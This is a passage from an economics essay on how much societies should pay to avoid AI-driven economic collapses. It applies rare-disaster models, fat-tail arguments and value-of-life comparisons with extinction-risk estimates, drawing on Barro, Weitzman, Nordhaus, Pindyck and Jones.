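Since q is unknown, it may be more useful to ask how large it must be for a given budget to be worthwhile. One percent of GDP a year is a convenient benchmark because Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that spending at least this much to mitigate AI risk is justified in most of the cases he considers. The formula for a recurring hazard gives the break-even value as

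q = (0.99^(−½) − 1) / (V × k) = 0.000243 / k.

The table gives the break-even chance per year if the spending removes the whole danger.

| Lasting fall in consumption | γ = 2 | γ = 3 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1 in 360 | 1 in 390 | 1 in 430 |
| 30% | 1 in 880 | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 1,300 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 3,100 | 1 in 4,800 |
| 70% | 1 in 4,800 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 25,000 |

For a one-time risk of a halving, the spending breaks even at a probability of 1.0 percent when γ is 2 and 0.44 percent when γ is 4. For a one-time risk of a 30 percent fall, the break-even probabilities are 2.4 and 1.6 percent.

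The 15 percent row matches a scenario in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), in which a shutdown is followed by decades of economic dislocation. The playbook puts the cost at $16.7 trillion, or 15 percent of world GDP, by analogy with the first three years of the Great Depression, and calls this estimate extremely conservative. If world output stayed 15 percent lower, the loss would be $16.7 trillion every year, with a present value of about $345 trillion when V is 20.7. A budget of 1 percent of world GDP is about $1.1 trillion a year.

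The break-even probabilities are low, but less favourable assumptions raise them quickly. With γ at 3, the break-even probability for a collapse that halves consumption is 1 in 3,100. It rises to about 1 in 400 if consumption later recovers half of the loss and the policy removes only half of the danger. Barro's model also treats consumption and GDP as equal. If households instead consume two thirds of GDP, a budget of 1 percent of GDP paid for entirely by cutting consumption would reduce consumption by 1.5 percent, and the break-even probability would be 50 percent higher.

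### What forecasters say about the probability

No survey covers the chance of a survivable collapse of a given size, but some cover milder or more severe events. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and a 1 percent chance if it is slow. Spread evenly over the period, these are annual chances of about 1 in 480 and 1 in 2,400.

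If a survivable halving of consumption were just as likely, the rapid-progress figure would justify the budget at every γ in the table, and the slow-progress figure would justify it at a γ of 3 or 4 but not quite at 2. But there is no strong reason to think the probabilities are equal. An attack on payment systems could halve consumption while killing few people, and a pandemic could kill a tenth of humanity while changing the survivors' consumption per person much less.

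The same survey also covered a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert put the chance of this by 2050 at 62 percent, or about 4 percent a year. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure. Any sudden AI-driven collapse large enough to count as a consumption disaster would also cross this threshold, so a consistent forecaster who accepts the 62 percent cannot put q above about 4 percent. That limit is nearly two hundred times the break-even value for a halving with γ at 4, so it does little to show whether q is above or below break-even.

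Growth forecasts are no more precise. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists for a range as well as a best guess. If AI progress is rapid, their median forecast for American growth is 3.5 percent a year between 2045 and 2049, and the 10th percentile, the low end of the range, is 1.0 percent. A 10th percentile doesn't measure how bad the worst tenth of outcomes would be, so these answers are compatible with a chance of collapse anywhere from zero to nearly 10 percent over the five years, or at most about 2 percent a year. Every break-even value in the table falls inside that range.

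### Which inputs matter most

The next table varies one input at a time, again starting from 4.7 percent, and orders the inputs by how much they change the answer.

| Input | Range | Willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a collapse (q) | 0.01% to 1% | 0.5% to 35% |
| Size of the collapse (b) | 30% to 70% | 1.3% to 21% |
| Relative risk aversion (γ) | 2 to 6.4 | 2.0% to 14% |
| Share of the loss that lasts | Half to all | 0.9% to 4.7% |
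| How long the danger lasts | 10 years to forever | 1.8% to 4.7% |
| Share of the danger that policy removes | 44% to all | 2.1% to 4.7% |
| Price-dividend ratio (V) | 18.7 to 37.1 | 4.2% to 8.1% |
| Inverse elasticity of substitution (θ), with V fixed | 0.25 to 4 | 4.6% to 5.1% |

The order depends partly on the ranges. The range for q is wide because the surveys give no basis for a narrower one. When the danger is small, a tenfold error in q produces nearly a tenfold error in the payment. The ranges for γ and V come from calibrated models, and the 44 percent comes from expert opinion about unspecified policies.

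The effect of risk aversion, γ, also depends on the size of the loss. Raising γ from 2 to 6.4 multiplies the payment by seven for a halving but only by two and a half for a 30 percent fall. For a moderate collapse, the long-disputed value of γ matters less than whether the yearly chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. For a very deep collapse, γ and the size of the loss can matter as much as the probability. For example, raising b from 50 to 70 percent increases the payment about as much as making a halving five times as likely.

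## Collapses deeper than any in the record

The deepest collapses affect these valuations most, but there is the least evidence about them. The worst of the 99 consumption disasters that Barro and Jin studied was a fall of 68 percent. An AI collapse could be deeper, for example if it disabled power, payments and food distribution in every large economy at once. To value such a collapse, an economist has to assume that the pattern among recorded disasters also holds for larger ones.

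### Extending the power law

Under a power law, the chance that a disaster destroys more than a fraction b of consumption is

[z₀ × (1−b)]^α,

where z₀ is the ratio of normal consumption to consumption in the smallest disaster counted. For a smallest fall of 9.5 percent, z₀ is 1.105. With α at 4, a disaster has a (1.105 × 0.5)⁴ = 9.3 percent chance of exceeding 50 percent, and a (1.105 × 0.1)⁴ = 0.015 percent chance of exceeding 90 percent.

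Both figures are too high, because an exponent of about 4 fits only declines of more than 27.5 percent. Barro and Jin's two-part curve roughly halves the estimated chance of a very deep decline.

| Size of fall | Single power law, α = 4 | Two-part curve | Number among the 99 disasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | 9.3% | 4.8% | 5 |
| More than 64% | 2.5% | 1.2% | 1 |
| More than 90% | 1 in 6,700 | 1 in 17,000 | 0 |

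The record provides almost no way to check the last row. Even if falls of more than 90 percent were fifty times as common as the two-part curve implies, a sample of 99 disasters would have a three-in-four chance of containing none.

At least one country outside these data has come close. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) examines output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, including many poor ones that Barro and Jin's data leave out. Liberia's output per person fell by 89 percent between 1984 and 1994, during its civil war. The Democratic Republic of Congo, Iraq and Afghanistan each lost 70 percent or more within a decade. Barro and Jin's curve for GDP implies one fall as deep as Liberia's in about 140,000 country-years, and Nordhaus's data cover fewer than 11,000. Liberia may have been extraordinarily unlucky, or its statistics may be wrong, but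 the curve may also understate the risk of such falls in countries unlike those used to estimate it.

Very deep falls matter despite their rarity because of how the valuation weights them. In the formula for willingness to pay, a disaster counts in proportion to (1−b)^(1−γ). With γ at 4, that is 8 for a halving and 1,000 for a 90 percent fall. Under the single power law, the share of the total weight that comes from falls above 64 percent, the largest in Barro's 2006 sample, is

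(2.78 / 1.105)^(γ−1−α).

This share is 40 percent when γ is 4 and 16 percent when γ is 3. With the two-part curve, the shares are 27 and 9 percent, even though these falls account for only 4 percent of the consumption that disasters destroy. Similarly, Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, attributes around half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate change to outcomes with a probability of 5 percent or less.

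### When the payment becomes infinite

As disasters get larger, their probability density falls in proportion to z^(−(α+1)), while their weight in the payment rises in proportion to z^(γ−1), so the total is finite only if γ < α + 1. A finite equity premium requires the stricter condition γ < α. Both conditions use the 2011 definition of α, which is 1 less than the exponent in the 2009 version by Barro and Jin.

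With α at 4.16, the premium is infinite once γ reaches 4.16, and the payment is infinite once γ reaches 5.16. An infinite expected loss means people would give up almost all their consumption to remove the risk, however unlikely the disaster. The estimate of α is too imprecise to rule this out even at moderate risk aversion. Its confidence interval extends down to 2.66, and a γ of 4 makes the payment infinite at any α of 3 or less.

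Setting a limit on the loss and then raising it shows how much the unobserved disasters matter. The next table gives the share of consumption that people would pay every year to remove a 0.1 percent yearly chance of an AI collapse, if the collapse's size followed the two-part curve. It uses the recurring-hazard formula with V at 20.7 and θ at 0.5, and counts any fall beyond the limit as equal to the limit.

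| Largest possible fall | γ = 3 | γ = 4 | γ = 5 | γ = 6.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64% | 0.9% | 1.2% | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| 90% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 3.5% | 20% |
| 99% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 5.7% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 0.9% | 1.7% | 7.1% | 99.9% |
| No limit | 0.9% | 1.7% | 10.3% | 100% |

The choice of limit makes little difference to the payment when γ is 3 or 4. At 5 the payment is finite, but nearly half of it comes from falls of more than 99 percent, for which there is no record. At 6.4, the value that fits the model with recoveries, the payment depends entirely on the limit. The first two columns are reassuring only if the exponent is about 4.

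Allowing for default on government bills, as Barro and Jin suggest, can keep the premium finite, but it does not change the payment, which does not depend on what bills return. Default during a collapse leaves society no better off, so the expected loss is still infinite.

### Hanson's argument that downturns are not existential

In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson drew a more comforting conclusion from the same research in *Downturns Are Not Existential Risks*, a post on Overcoming Bias. Hanson argued that epidemics, wars and earthquakes have long tails, so most of the expected harm comes from the largest possible events, which could plausibly threaten humanity's existence. Economic downturns don't seem to have a long tail. That would require an exponent of 2 or less, and Barro and Jin had estimated one near 5, with a confidence interval of 3.5 to 7.

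Hanson used the 2009 definition, so the threshold of 2 corresponds to an α of 1 in the later one. Below that value, the average of z is infinite and the largest events dominate it. The estimates are well above this threshold, and Hanson's conclusion seems right for ordinary recessions and financial crises. But the threshold depends on what is averaged, so a tail that is short by Hanson's standard can still dominate a risk-averse society's valuation. For the well-being of people with a γ of 4, the expected loss is infinite at any α up to 3, and 3 lies inside the confidence interval.

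Because consumption figures leave out the dead, they are also a poor measure of whether a danger is existential. Wars are on Hanson's list of long-tailed dangers, and they caused nearly all the deepest consumption disasters. The same war can therefore belong to a long-tailed distribution of deaths and a shorter-tailed distribution of lost consumption. Nordhaus compared the 25 deadliest natural disasters since 1950 with the growth that followed and found that none had caused a major economic disaster. In the ten years after the Chinese flood of 1959, which killed two million people according to his data, output per person rose slightly.

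Extrapolating from past causes to new ones is even less reliable. The exponent describes the mixture of wars, revolutions and financial crises that occurred after 1870, not economies in general, and a new kind of danger could have a different one. Suppose AI collapses had a yearly chance of only 0.01 percent but an α of 1. They would be 380 times rarer than the disasters in the record, but about 11 percent of them would be falls of more than 90 percent, compared with 1 in 17,000 disasters from older causes. AI would then cause falls that deep about five times as often as all the older causes together. A century and a half of data on wars and depressions would look much the same whether or not this danger existed.

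Nothing shows that AI collapses have such a low exponent. A failure that spreads through shared software might stop at the systems that use that software, which would give the distribution an upper limit. Hanson's argument gives no reason to expect either the low exponent or the limit.

### Learning about the worst case from limited data

Martin Weitzman argued that the problem arises even without choosing a power law, because someone who starts with a thin-tailed distribution should end up with a fat-tailed one if they have to learn its spread from data. *Structural Uncertainty and the Value of Statistical Life* (Weitzman 2007) works through an example that John Geweke published in 2001.

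Let y be the logarithm of future consumption relative to today's, and suppose it follows a bell curve. If people know the curve's mean and standard deviation, extreme losses are so rare that the expected loss is finite. Now suppose they know the mean, μ, but have to estimate the standard deviation from n observations. The true spread could be larger than it looks, so they have to average over many bell curves, some of them much wider than the data suggest. The result is the Student-t distribution, with density proportional to

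[1 + (y−μ)² / (n × v)]^(−(n+1)/2),

where v is the variance in the sample. Near the middle, this looks almost the same as the bell curve, but far from the middle it is very different. With 20 observations, an outcome at least five standard deviations below the mean has a probability of 1 in 29,000. If the standard deviation were known, it would be 1 in 3.5 million.

An extra dollar is worth e^(−γy), which grows exponentially as y falls, while the Student-t density shrinks only as a power of y. The average value of an extra dollar is therefore infinite for any positive γ. More observations make extreme outcomes less likely, but no finite number of them makes the average finite. The tail is also much fatter than Barro and Jin's, because their power law applies to the ratio z and Weitzman's applies to its logarithm, so no value of α describes it. Willingness to pay is infinite whenever γ is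 above 1.

*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) extended this to a wide class of distributions and utility functions and called the result the dismal theorem. The theorem assumes that, before seeing any data, people consider very large spreads unlikely but not too unlikely. If they initially consider such spreads unlikely enough, the expected loss is finite, but its size depends on that initial belief.

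Weitzman's main example was how much the planet warms when greenhouse gases double. He drew on 22 scientific studies, added a rough allowance for gases that warming itself would release, and assumed a 5 percent chance that warming would eventually exceed 10°C and a 1 percent chance that it would exceed 20°C. He called these figures "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". He argued that this crudeness is a reason to take the tail more seriously, because it makes the distribution wide.

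Barro's calculation treats the probability and sizes of disasters as known, although they are estimated from the world wars and one global depression. The uncertainty is greater for AI-driven collapses, because there are no observations of them, only forecasts and models. A valuation that uses a single distribution of sizes leaves out the uncertainty about whether that distribution is right, and this uncertainty adds weight to the extremes.

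### What Nordhaus disputed

Nordhaus thought the theorem was a useful warning but that it relied on very strong assumptions, including that utility falls to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero. Suppose it would cost $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that might hit the Earth. Under power utility with γ above 1, the world should pay even if the chance of a collision were one in 10^1,000,000. Actual societies accept small chances of ruin when eliminating them is very expensive.

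Nordhaus also questioned the claim that the data cannot limit the spread. Ice cores record temperature and carbon dioxide over 400,000 years. Because warming also releases carbon dioxide, a simple comparison of the two overstates the effect of the gas on temperature, so the result can serve as an upper limit. Nordhaus used it to get a ceiling of about 11°C of warming per doubling, and he suggested cutting off the distribution at around 12°C. Weitzman answered this kind of argument by saying that a limit on temperature does not limit damage, because nobody knows what so much warming would do to human welfare.

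Nordhaus then estimated the tail exponent of past economic collapses, finding 4.2 for all falls in output of more than about 15 percent and 3.9 for the 50 largest disasters in the data of Nakamura and colleagues. He concluded that the tail was not fat enough for the theorem to apply. With an exponent of 3, he wrote, the expected value of an extra dollar would be infinite only if γ were at least 4, which he considered higher than people's normal risk aversion. This threshold is one too high. For an exponent estimated this way, the expected value of an extra dollar becomes infinite at a γ of 3, and 4 is the threshold for willingness to pay.

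His own figures for the most extreme cases are less reassuring than his conclusion. For falls of more than 70 percent, Nordhaus estimates an exponent of only 2.4, which makes willingness to pay infinite when γ is 3.4 or more, a level within the range disaster models use. But the observations at the far end of this tail all come from Liberia, and because he counted overlapping ten-year periods, the estimate is less precise than its standard error of 0.75 implies. One country's civil war is a poor basis for a valuation, but the low estimate is still a reason not to treat the higher exponents as settled.

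A more practical objection to the dismal theorem is that an infinite expected loss does not imply that spending money would reduce it. If expected well-being is minus infinity both with and without a policy, the calculation cannot rank the two. If no affordable program could stop the largest asteroids, they should not affect how much to spend on stopping smaller ones. Likewise, protection against moderate AI-driven outages can be worth buying even if it would be useless in a much deeper collapse.

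Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, concluded that no universal rule determines when cost-benefit analysis applies. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, maintained that unlikely catastrophes are almost bound to have a large influence on such analysis. The two positions are compatible, because Nordhaus denied only that such catastrophes always outweigh everything else.

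### Limits on how bad a collapse can be

Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, traced the problem to the utility function. When consumption is close to zero, an extra dollar should be extremely valuable, but not infinitely so. If its value has an upper limit, its expected value is finite for any distribution.

To show the effect, Pindyck assumed that warming of T degrees divides consumption by 1 + T, and compared two distributions of T. Both give about a 10 percent chance of at least 4.5°C, but the chance of at least 10°C is 0.7 percent under the thin-tailed distribution and 4.1 percent under the fat-tailed one. With γ at 2, the average value of an extra dollar is 13 times its normal value under the thin-tailed distribution and infinite under the fat-tailed one. If the dollar's value instead stops rising after 5°C of warming, when 83 percent of consumption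 is gone, the averages are 10.4 times normal for the thin tail and 7.9 for the fat one. The thin-tailed distribution gives the higher figure because it puts more probability on moderately bad outcomes. In this version of the example, its figure is higher for any cut-off up to nearly 10°C.

Pindyck says that in the infinite case society should give up close to 100 percent of GDP. That overstates willingness to pay in this example, where α is 4/3. Because α is below γ but above γ − 1, willingness to pay is finite even without a limit on utility, by the condition given earlier. People would give up 75 percent of consumption to prevent all warming under the fat-tailed distribution and 67 percent under the thin-tailed one. Raising γ to 3 increases these figures to 100 percent and 72 percent.

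Weitzman proposed a different limit, a floor on consumption derived from the value of a statistical life. Below the floor, people are no worse off than if they were dead. If a life is worth L times a year's consumption, the floor as a share of normal consumption is

[1 + (γ−1) × L]^(−1/(γ−1)).

Weitzman took L to be roughly 100, which puts the floor at 1 percent of normal consumption when γ is 2. He thought the value of civilization might be far higher, and raising L to 1,000 lowers the floor to 0.1 percent.

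The floor depends heavily on γ. With L at 100, it is 15 percent of normal consumption when γ is 4 and 31 percent when γ is 6.4. These values seem too high, since billions of people have lived on less than a third of what the average American consumes without regarding their lives as worthless. Still, the floor makes the payments finite. For the AI hazard in the table of limits, people with a γ of 4 would pay 1.5 percent of consumption if L is 100 and 1.6 percent if L is 1,000. With a γ of 6.4, they would pay 4.7 percent if L is 100 and 8.5 percent if L is 1,000, instead of everything they have.

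Weitzman warned that such limits replace infinity with a large number that depends on an arbitrary choice. These results support his warning when γ is 6.4 but not when it is 4, where a tenfold change in L hardly matters. The size of the problem therefore depends on both γ and α, and an analyst can measure it by changing the limit and recalculating.

People need a minimum of food, water and shelter to stay alive, which limits how far consumption can fall in a survivable AI collapse. In a rich country, that minimum is a small fraction of normal consumption, so a survivable fall could in principle exceed 90 percent if people shared what was left, but it could not approach 100 percent. Deeper falls belong in a separate calculation about deaths, because including them here through the tail of a power law would count lives as if they were lost income.

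### Climate policy as a precedent

Economists have already used disaster models to value protection against a danger with no historical record. Barro applied his model to the environment in *Environmental Protection, Rare Disasters and Discount Rates* (2015). In it, a society spends part of its GDP to lower the probability of an environmental disaster, and its risk aversion has to be high enough to explain the equity premium. Barro found that the best level of spending can be a significant share of GDP even at ordinary discount rates. That level depends heavily on how much the spending lowers the probability, which cannot be inferred from asset prices.

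Kent Daniel, Robert Litterman and Gernot Wagner took a similar approach to the price of carbon. Columbia Business School's *The High Cost of Climate Uncertainty* (2015) describes how they inferred Americans' tolerance for risk from 140 years of returns, in which stocks earned 6.4 percent a year after inflation and bonds 1.6 percent. They combined it with a model in which warming may cause disasters. They found that a carbon tax should start high and fall as people learn how bad climate change will be, whereas most proposals start low and rise gradually. The tax would amount to about 2 percent of GDP. The cost to society is smaller than that, because a government can use the revenue to cut other taxes, so the figure is not an estimate of willingness to pay.

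Both studies take people's attitude to risk from financial markets and their estimates of the danger from other sources. A valuation of an AI collapse has to do the same. The case for acting early is harder to apply to AI. In the carbon model, the price falls because uncertainty shrinks over time. AI systems may change so quickly that each generation brings new uncertainty, in which case spending might have to stay high or rise.

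Climate economists also have far more evidence to work with, including the physics of greenhouse gases and ice cores that set a ceiling on warming, but they still disagree enormously about the damage. At 10°C of warming, William Nordhaus's DICE model projects a 19 percent loss of consumption, while Pindyck's simple formula gives 91 percent. With γ at 4, an extra dollar would be worth 2.3 times its normal value after the first loss and about 14,600 times after the second. Estimates of the damage from a single AI failure, such as the loss of a country's payment system for six months, could differ just as widely. Tests of how long shops, hospitals and power companies can operate without the systems they depend on could narrow that range without anyone needing to know the exponent of a power law.

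## Comparison with valuations of extinction risk

Economists who value extinction risk usually start from what people pay for their own safety, not from stock returns. The value of a statistical life is the amount people give up for a small reduction in their risk of death, divided by that reduction. If workers accept $1,000 less in pay for a job whose risk of death is lower by 1 in 10,000, the value is $10 million. Multiplying this value by the chance of extinction estimates what each person would pay to eliminate that risk, which we can compare with the value of avoiding a survivable collapse.

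### What Jones's figures measure

Jones values a life at $10 million, in line with American government practice, or about 180 times average yearly consumption ($56,000 in 2023). His baseline is a one-time 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone ten years from now. He sets γ at 2 and gives no weight to future generations. In ten years, a typical person who is 40 today will have 30 years left to live instead of 40, and people discount the future by 1 percent a year, so the value of a life falls to about 120 years of consumption. Eliminating the risk is therefore worth about 1.2 years of GDP, which equals consumption in his model.

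How much to spend also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. Jones assumes that spending can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Across 10 million simulations with other parameter values, the best level of spending averages 8.1 percent of GDP a year. In a third of the simulations, it is best to spend nothing, because the risk is small or spending does little to reduce it.

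These spending figures look too high by Jones's own valuation. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years adds up to about 1.6 years of GDP, but removing the entire risk is worth only 1.2 years, and this spending removes only a third of the risk. The cause seems to be that the model divides time into ten-year periods but measures the value of a life in years of consumption, so it weighs the benefit against one year of spending instead of ten. The next table recalculates the optimum with both benefit and spending measured in years.

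| Case | Optimal yearly spending in Jones's model | With all ten years of spending counted |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 1% risk | 15.8% | 0% |
| 2% risk | 23.2% | 0% |
| 5% risk | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| 1% risk, one future generation included | 29.5% | 4.9% |

The 32.6 percent comes from applying his formula to a risk he does not list. With the correction, spending is worthwhile in roughly one in six of his simulated cases instead of two in three. Large budgets still make sense at higher risks, and the median AI researcher in a survey he cites put the risk at 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. The willingness to pay of 1.2 years doesn't have this problem, so it is the better figure to compare with a collapse.

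In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, a set of slides dated 2023 but about the 2025 paper, Danial Lashkari raised several doubts about the approach, including whether an existential catastrophe has to end in death. Lashkari's alternatives were mass unemployment from automation, a concentration of economic and political power, and the loss of the fulfilment people get from work. Mass unemployment is close to the abrupt loss of labour income discussed earlier.

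Lashkari also questioned the survey probabilities, which may reflect how the questions were framed. He suggested that a cautious planner might choose the policy that does best under the worst plausible probability. That rule would matter even more for a survivable collapse, because no survey has asked about one directly. Another objection is that many proposals for making AI safer would also slow its development, so their cost includes lost growth as well as the money spent.

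### Two other estimates

*The Economics of p(doom)*, by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, gives much larger figures. If γ is 1 and the economy grows 30 percent a year once AI runs it, a planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. If γ is above 1, the planner would give up nearly all consumption or prefer not to build such AI at all.

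These results depend on how far people's consumption is above the level at which life is worth no more than death. Growiec and Prettner's numbers imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. In their model, an extra year of life is then worth about 11 years of consumption when γ is 1, and about 47,000 years when γ is 2. Jones's $10 million equals 4.5 years of consumption for each remaining year of life. When γ is 2, the planner therefore values life about ten thousand times as highly as people seem to value their own, and will pay almost anything. The results for γ above 1 are thus a poor guide to actual willingness to pay.

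In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the standard cost-benefit rules of US agencies. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI to calculate that the average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade.

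Shulman and Thornley then consider a package of measures that would cost less than $400 billion, of which at most $10 billion would go to AI safety and governance. If the package lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, it would be worth at least $646 billion to Americans. That figure uses a low value of life ($7 million) and a high discount rate (7 percent). They think a cut of 0.5 points is more likely. The benefits would then be more than five times the cost, or more than twenty times with a value of life of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3 percent. The size of the cut is their judgement, which they defend by asking whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand worlds that resemble ours.

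### Both dangers in one unit

The earlier formula for a one-time risk gives a share of consumption to be paid forever. Multiplying that share by the price-dividend ratio, V, turns it into a single sum measured in years of consumption. With γ at 4, people would pay 2.23 percent of consumption forever to remove a 1 percent chance of a halving. With V at 20.7, that is worth

0.0223 × 20.7 = 0.46 years of GDP,

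if consumption and GDP are equal, as they are in both Barro's model and Jones's. With γ at 2, the same protection is worth 0.2 years. The next table compares this with other dangers, each with a 1 percent chance of happening once.

| Danger removed | Value in years of GDP |
|---|---|
| Consumption falls by 30%, γ = 2 | 0.09 |
| Consumption falls by 30%, γ = 4 | 0.13 |
| Consumption halves, γ = 2 | 0.20 |
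| Consumption halves, γ = 4 | 0.46 |
| Consumption falls by 70%, γ = 2 | 0.47 |
| Consumption falls by 70%, γ = 4 | 2.0 |
| At least 5 billion people die, Shulman and Thornley, cautious assumptions | 0.35 |
| At least 5 billion people die, Shulman and Thornley, central assumptions | 0.87 |
| Extinction in ten years, Jones | 1.2 |
| Extinction now, Jones's value of life | 1.8 |
| Extinction now, *The Economics of p(doom)*, γ = 1 and growth of 1.75% | 3.6 |

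The collapses in the table happen immediately, so the fairest comparison is with immediate extinction. Preventing extinction is worth about four times as much as preventing a halving when γ is 4, and about nine times as much when γ is 2. Preventing a halving therefore justifies as much spending as preventing extinction if the halving is four to nine times as likely and costs the same to prevent. A 30 percent fall would have to be 14 to 20 times as likely.

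The comparison is rough because the models differ in more than the event they describe. Barro discounts future well-being by 5.2 percent a year and Jones by 1 percent. Barro separates γ from θ, while Jones uses power utility. A lasting collapse in Barro's model also harms people not yet born, whereas Jones's baseline counts only people alive today. Still, because most of the collapses reduce consumption by half or less, it is unsurprising that avoiding extinction is worth more than avoiding a collapse.

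### When a collapse counts as worse than extinction

The ordering reverses for deeper collapses. With γ at 4, removing a 1 percent chance of a 70 percent fall is worth 2.0 years of GDP, more than removing the same chance of extinction. The next table shows how large a lasting fall must be for removing a 1 percent chance of it to be worth 1.2 years of GDP, as much as removing Jones's extinction risk.

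| γ | Fall in consumption valued the same as extinction | Consumption left per American |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | $7,800 |
| 3 | 73% | $15,000 |
| 4 | 64% | $20,000 |
| 6.4 | 49% | $28,000 |

With a γ of 4, the calculation implies that consumption below about $20,000 per person a year is worse than extinction. Most people in the world live on less than that today. With a γ of 6.4, the value from the model with recoveries, it implies that even a lasting halving of consumption is worse than extinction.

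Adjusting for the differences between the models changes this result little. If extinction would be immediate, the threshold at a γ of 4 rises from 64 to 69 percent. If people also discount the loss of consumption at Jones's 1 percent a year over a remaining life of 40 years, it falls to 63 percent. Taiwan had a loss of about this size, 68 percent, in the Second World War, and its people survived and rebuilt. In these models, a lasting loss that deep would be about as bad as the death of the whole population.

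Some conflict is unavoidable with power utility and γ above 1. The value of a statistical life implies a finite utility loss from death, but utility has no lower limit as consumption falls, so some survivable fall in consumption must reduce utility by more than death does.

### Deaths and lost consumption in one model

Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, a paper published in 2021, build both kinds of loss into a single model. They convert a death into an equivalent fall in consumption. If a life is worth s times a person's lifetime consumption, death is as bad as living on a fraction ε of normal consumption, where

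ε = [1 + s(γ−1)]^(−1/(γ−1)).

Most estimates of s lie between 3 and 10, and they use 7. With γ at 2, ε is 0.125, so death is as bad as losing 88 percent of consumption. With γ at 4, the formula gives 0.36 (the paper prints 0.42, which does not follow from the formula), a loss of 64 percent. This closely matches the threshold calculated from Jones's numbers. Weitzman's floor on consumption has the same form but is lower, because he compared the value of a life with one year's consumption instead of a lifetime's.

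Martin and Pindyck write that living on a quarter of normal consumption is "still (for most people) far preferable to death". Their formula is consistent with this when γ is 2 but implies the opposite when γ is 4.

The conversion is more convincing for catastrophes that kill a small part of the population. An event that kills 5 percent of people at random and leaves the survivors' consumption unchanged is as bad as a 26 percent fall in everyone's consumption when γ is 2, and a 21 percent fall when γ is 4. By the same formula, killing 1 percent is as bad as a fall of about 6 percent. A collapse that nearly everyone survives can therefore cause much of its harm through deaths, which Barro's calculation leaves out.

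In the full model, pandemics and economic disasters strike independently. In the milder of two calibrations, a pandemic has a 2 percent chance of starting each year and kills 4 percent of the population on average. With γ at 3, people would give up about 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid pandemics and 23 percent to avoid economic disasters. The model's formula gives about 29 percent for avoiding both, less than the sum. If economic disasters were not a risk, people would give up about a third less to avoid pandemics. This interaction, like the one in Martin and Pindyck's earlier work, depends on power utility with γ above 1.

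### Which assumption has to give way

Valuing lives more highly could remove the conflict, but with γ at 4, a life would have to be worth roughly $400 million before a 90 percent fall was no worse than death. The American Department of Transportation uses about $7 million to $16.5 million. Counting future generations helps, since extinction also prevents their lives. Jones's version with one future generation raises the value of removing a 1 percent extinction risk to about 4.5 years of GDP, but moves the threshold only to between 75 and 80 percent. Someone who gives great weight to all the generations that could follow would consider extinction far worse than any collapse from which people recover.

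The usual value of a statistical life may also be too high for valuing extinction, because it comes from people's choices about small risks. Martin and Pindyck point out that applying it to every American gives about $3,000 trillion, nearly four times the present value of 40 years of American GDP. They also cite an estimate by Julien Hugonnier and colleagues that a person would pay only $447,000 to avoid certain death, although the same data imply a value of a statistical life of $8.4 million. People can't pay more than they have, so the lower figure doesn't show that they care little about dying. But using a lower value of life for extinction would make the conflict worse, because avoiding even shallower collapses would then be worth more than avoiding extinction.

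Lowering γ is more effective. At a γ of 1, consumption would have to fall to about $140 a year before a collapse counted as worse than extinction. But disasters would then explain only 0.3 percentage points of the equity premium, which would remove the main evidence for the valuation of a collapse. A γ of 2 fits neither kind of evidence well, because it puts the threshold at $7,800, still more than many people live on, and explains only a small part of the premium.

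The remaining possibility is that one power function cannot describe both choices. Evidence on how the value of life changes with income supports this. In the simplest model, when income rises by 1 percent, the value of a statistical life should rise by more than γ percent, because the rich have more to lose by dying and less use for an extra dollar. With γ at 4, doubling income would raise the value of a statistical life more than 16-fold. Studies find that a 1 percent rise in income raises it by only 0.5 to 1 percent, from which Lashkari derives a γ of 0.3 to 0.8. Louis Kaplow showed in 2005 that such estimates are inconsistent with a γ above 1, as Martin and Pindyck note.

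This last explanation seems the most plausible. Stock returns provide some evidence about losses of a quarter or a half, but hardly any about whether life on a small fraction of normal consumption is worth living. They don't require γ to be the same at very low consumption. Changing the utility function only for the deepest falls would still affect the calibration, because those falls account for much of the equity premium. Matching the premium might then require a γ above 4.

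A simple safeguard is a floor like Weitzman's, set so that no survivable collapse counts as worse than extinction. If γ is 4 and the yearly chance of collapse is 0.1 percent, capping the loss at the 64 percent threshold lowers the payment to avoid a 70 percent fall from 21 to about 12 percent of consumption, and the payment to avoid a 90 percent fall from 95 to about 12 percent. The payment to avoid a halving stays at 4.7 percent. With the cap, preventing a 70 percent fall is worth as much as preventing extinction. That still seems too high, so 12 percent is better read as an upper bound than as an estimate.
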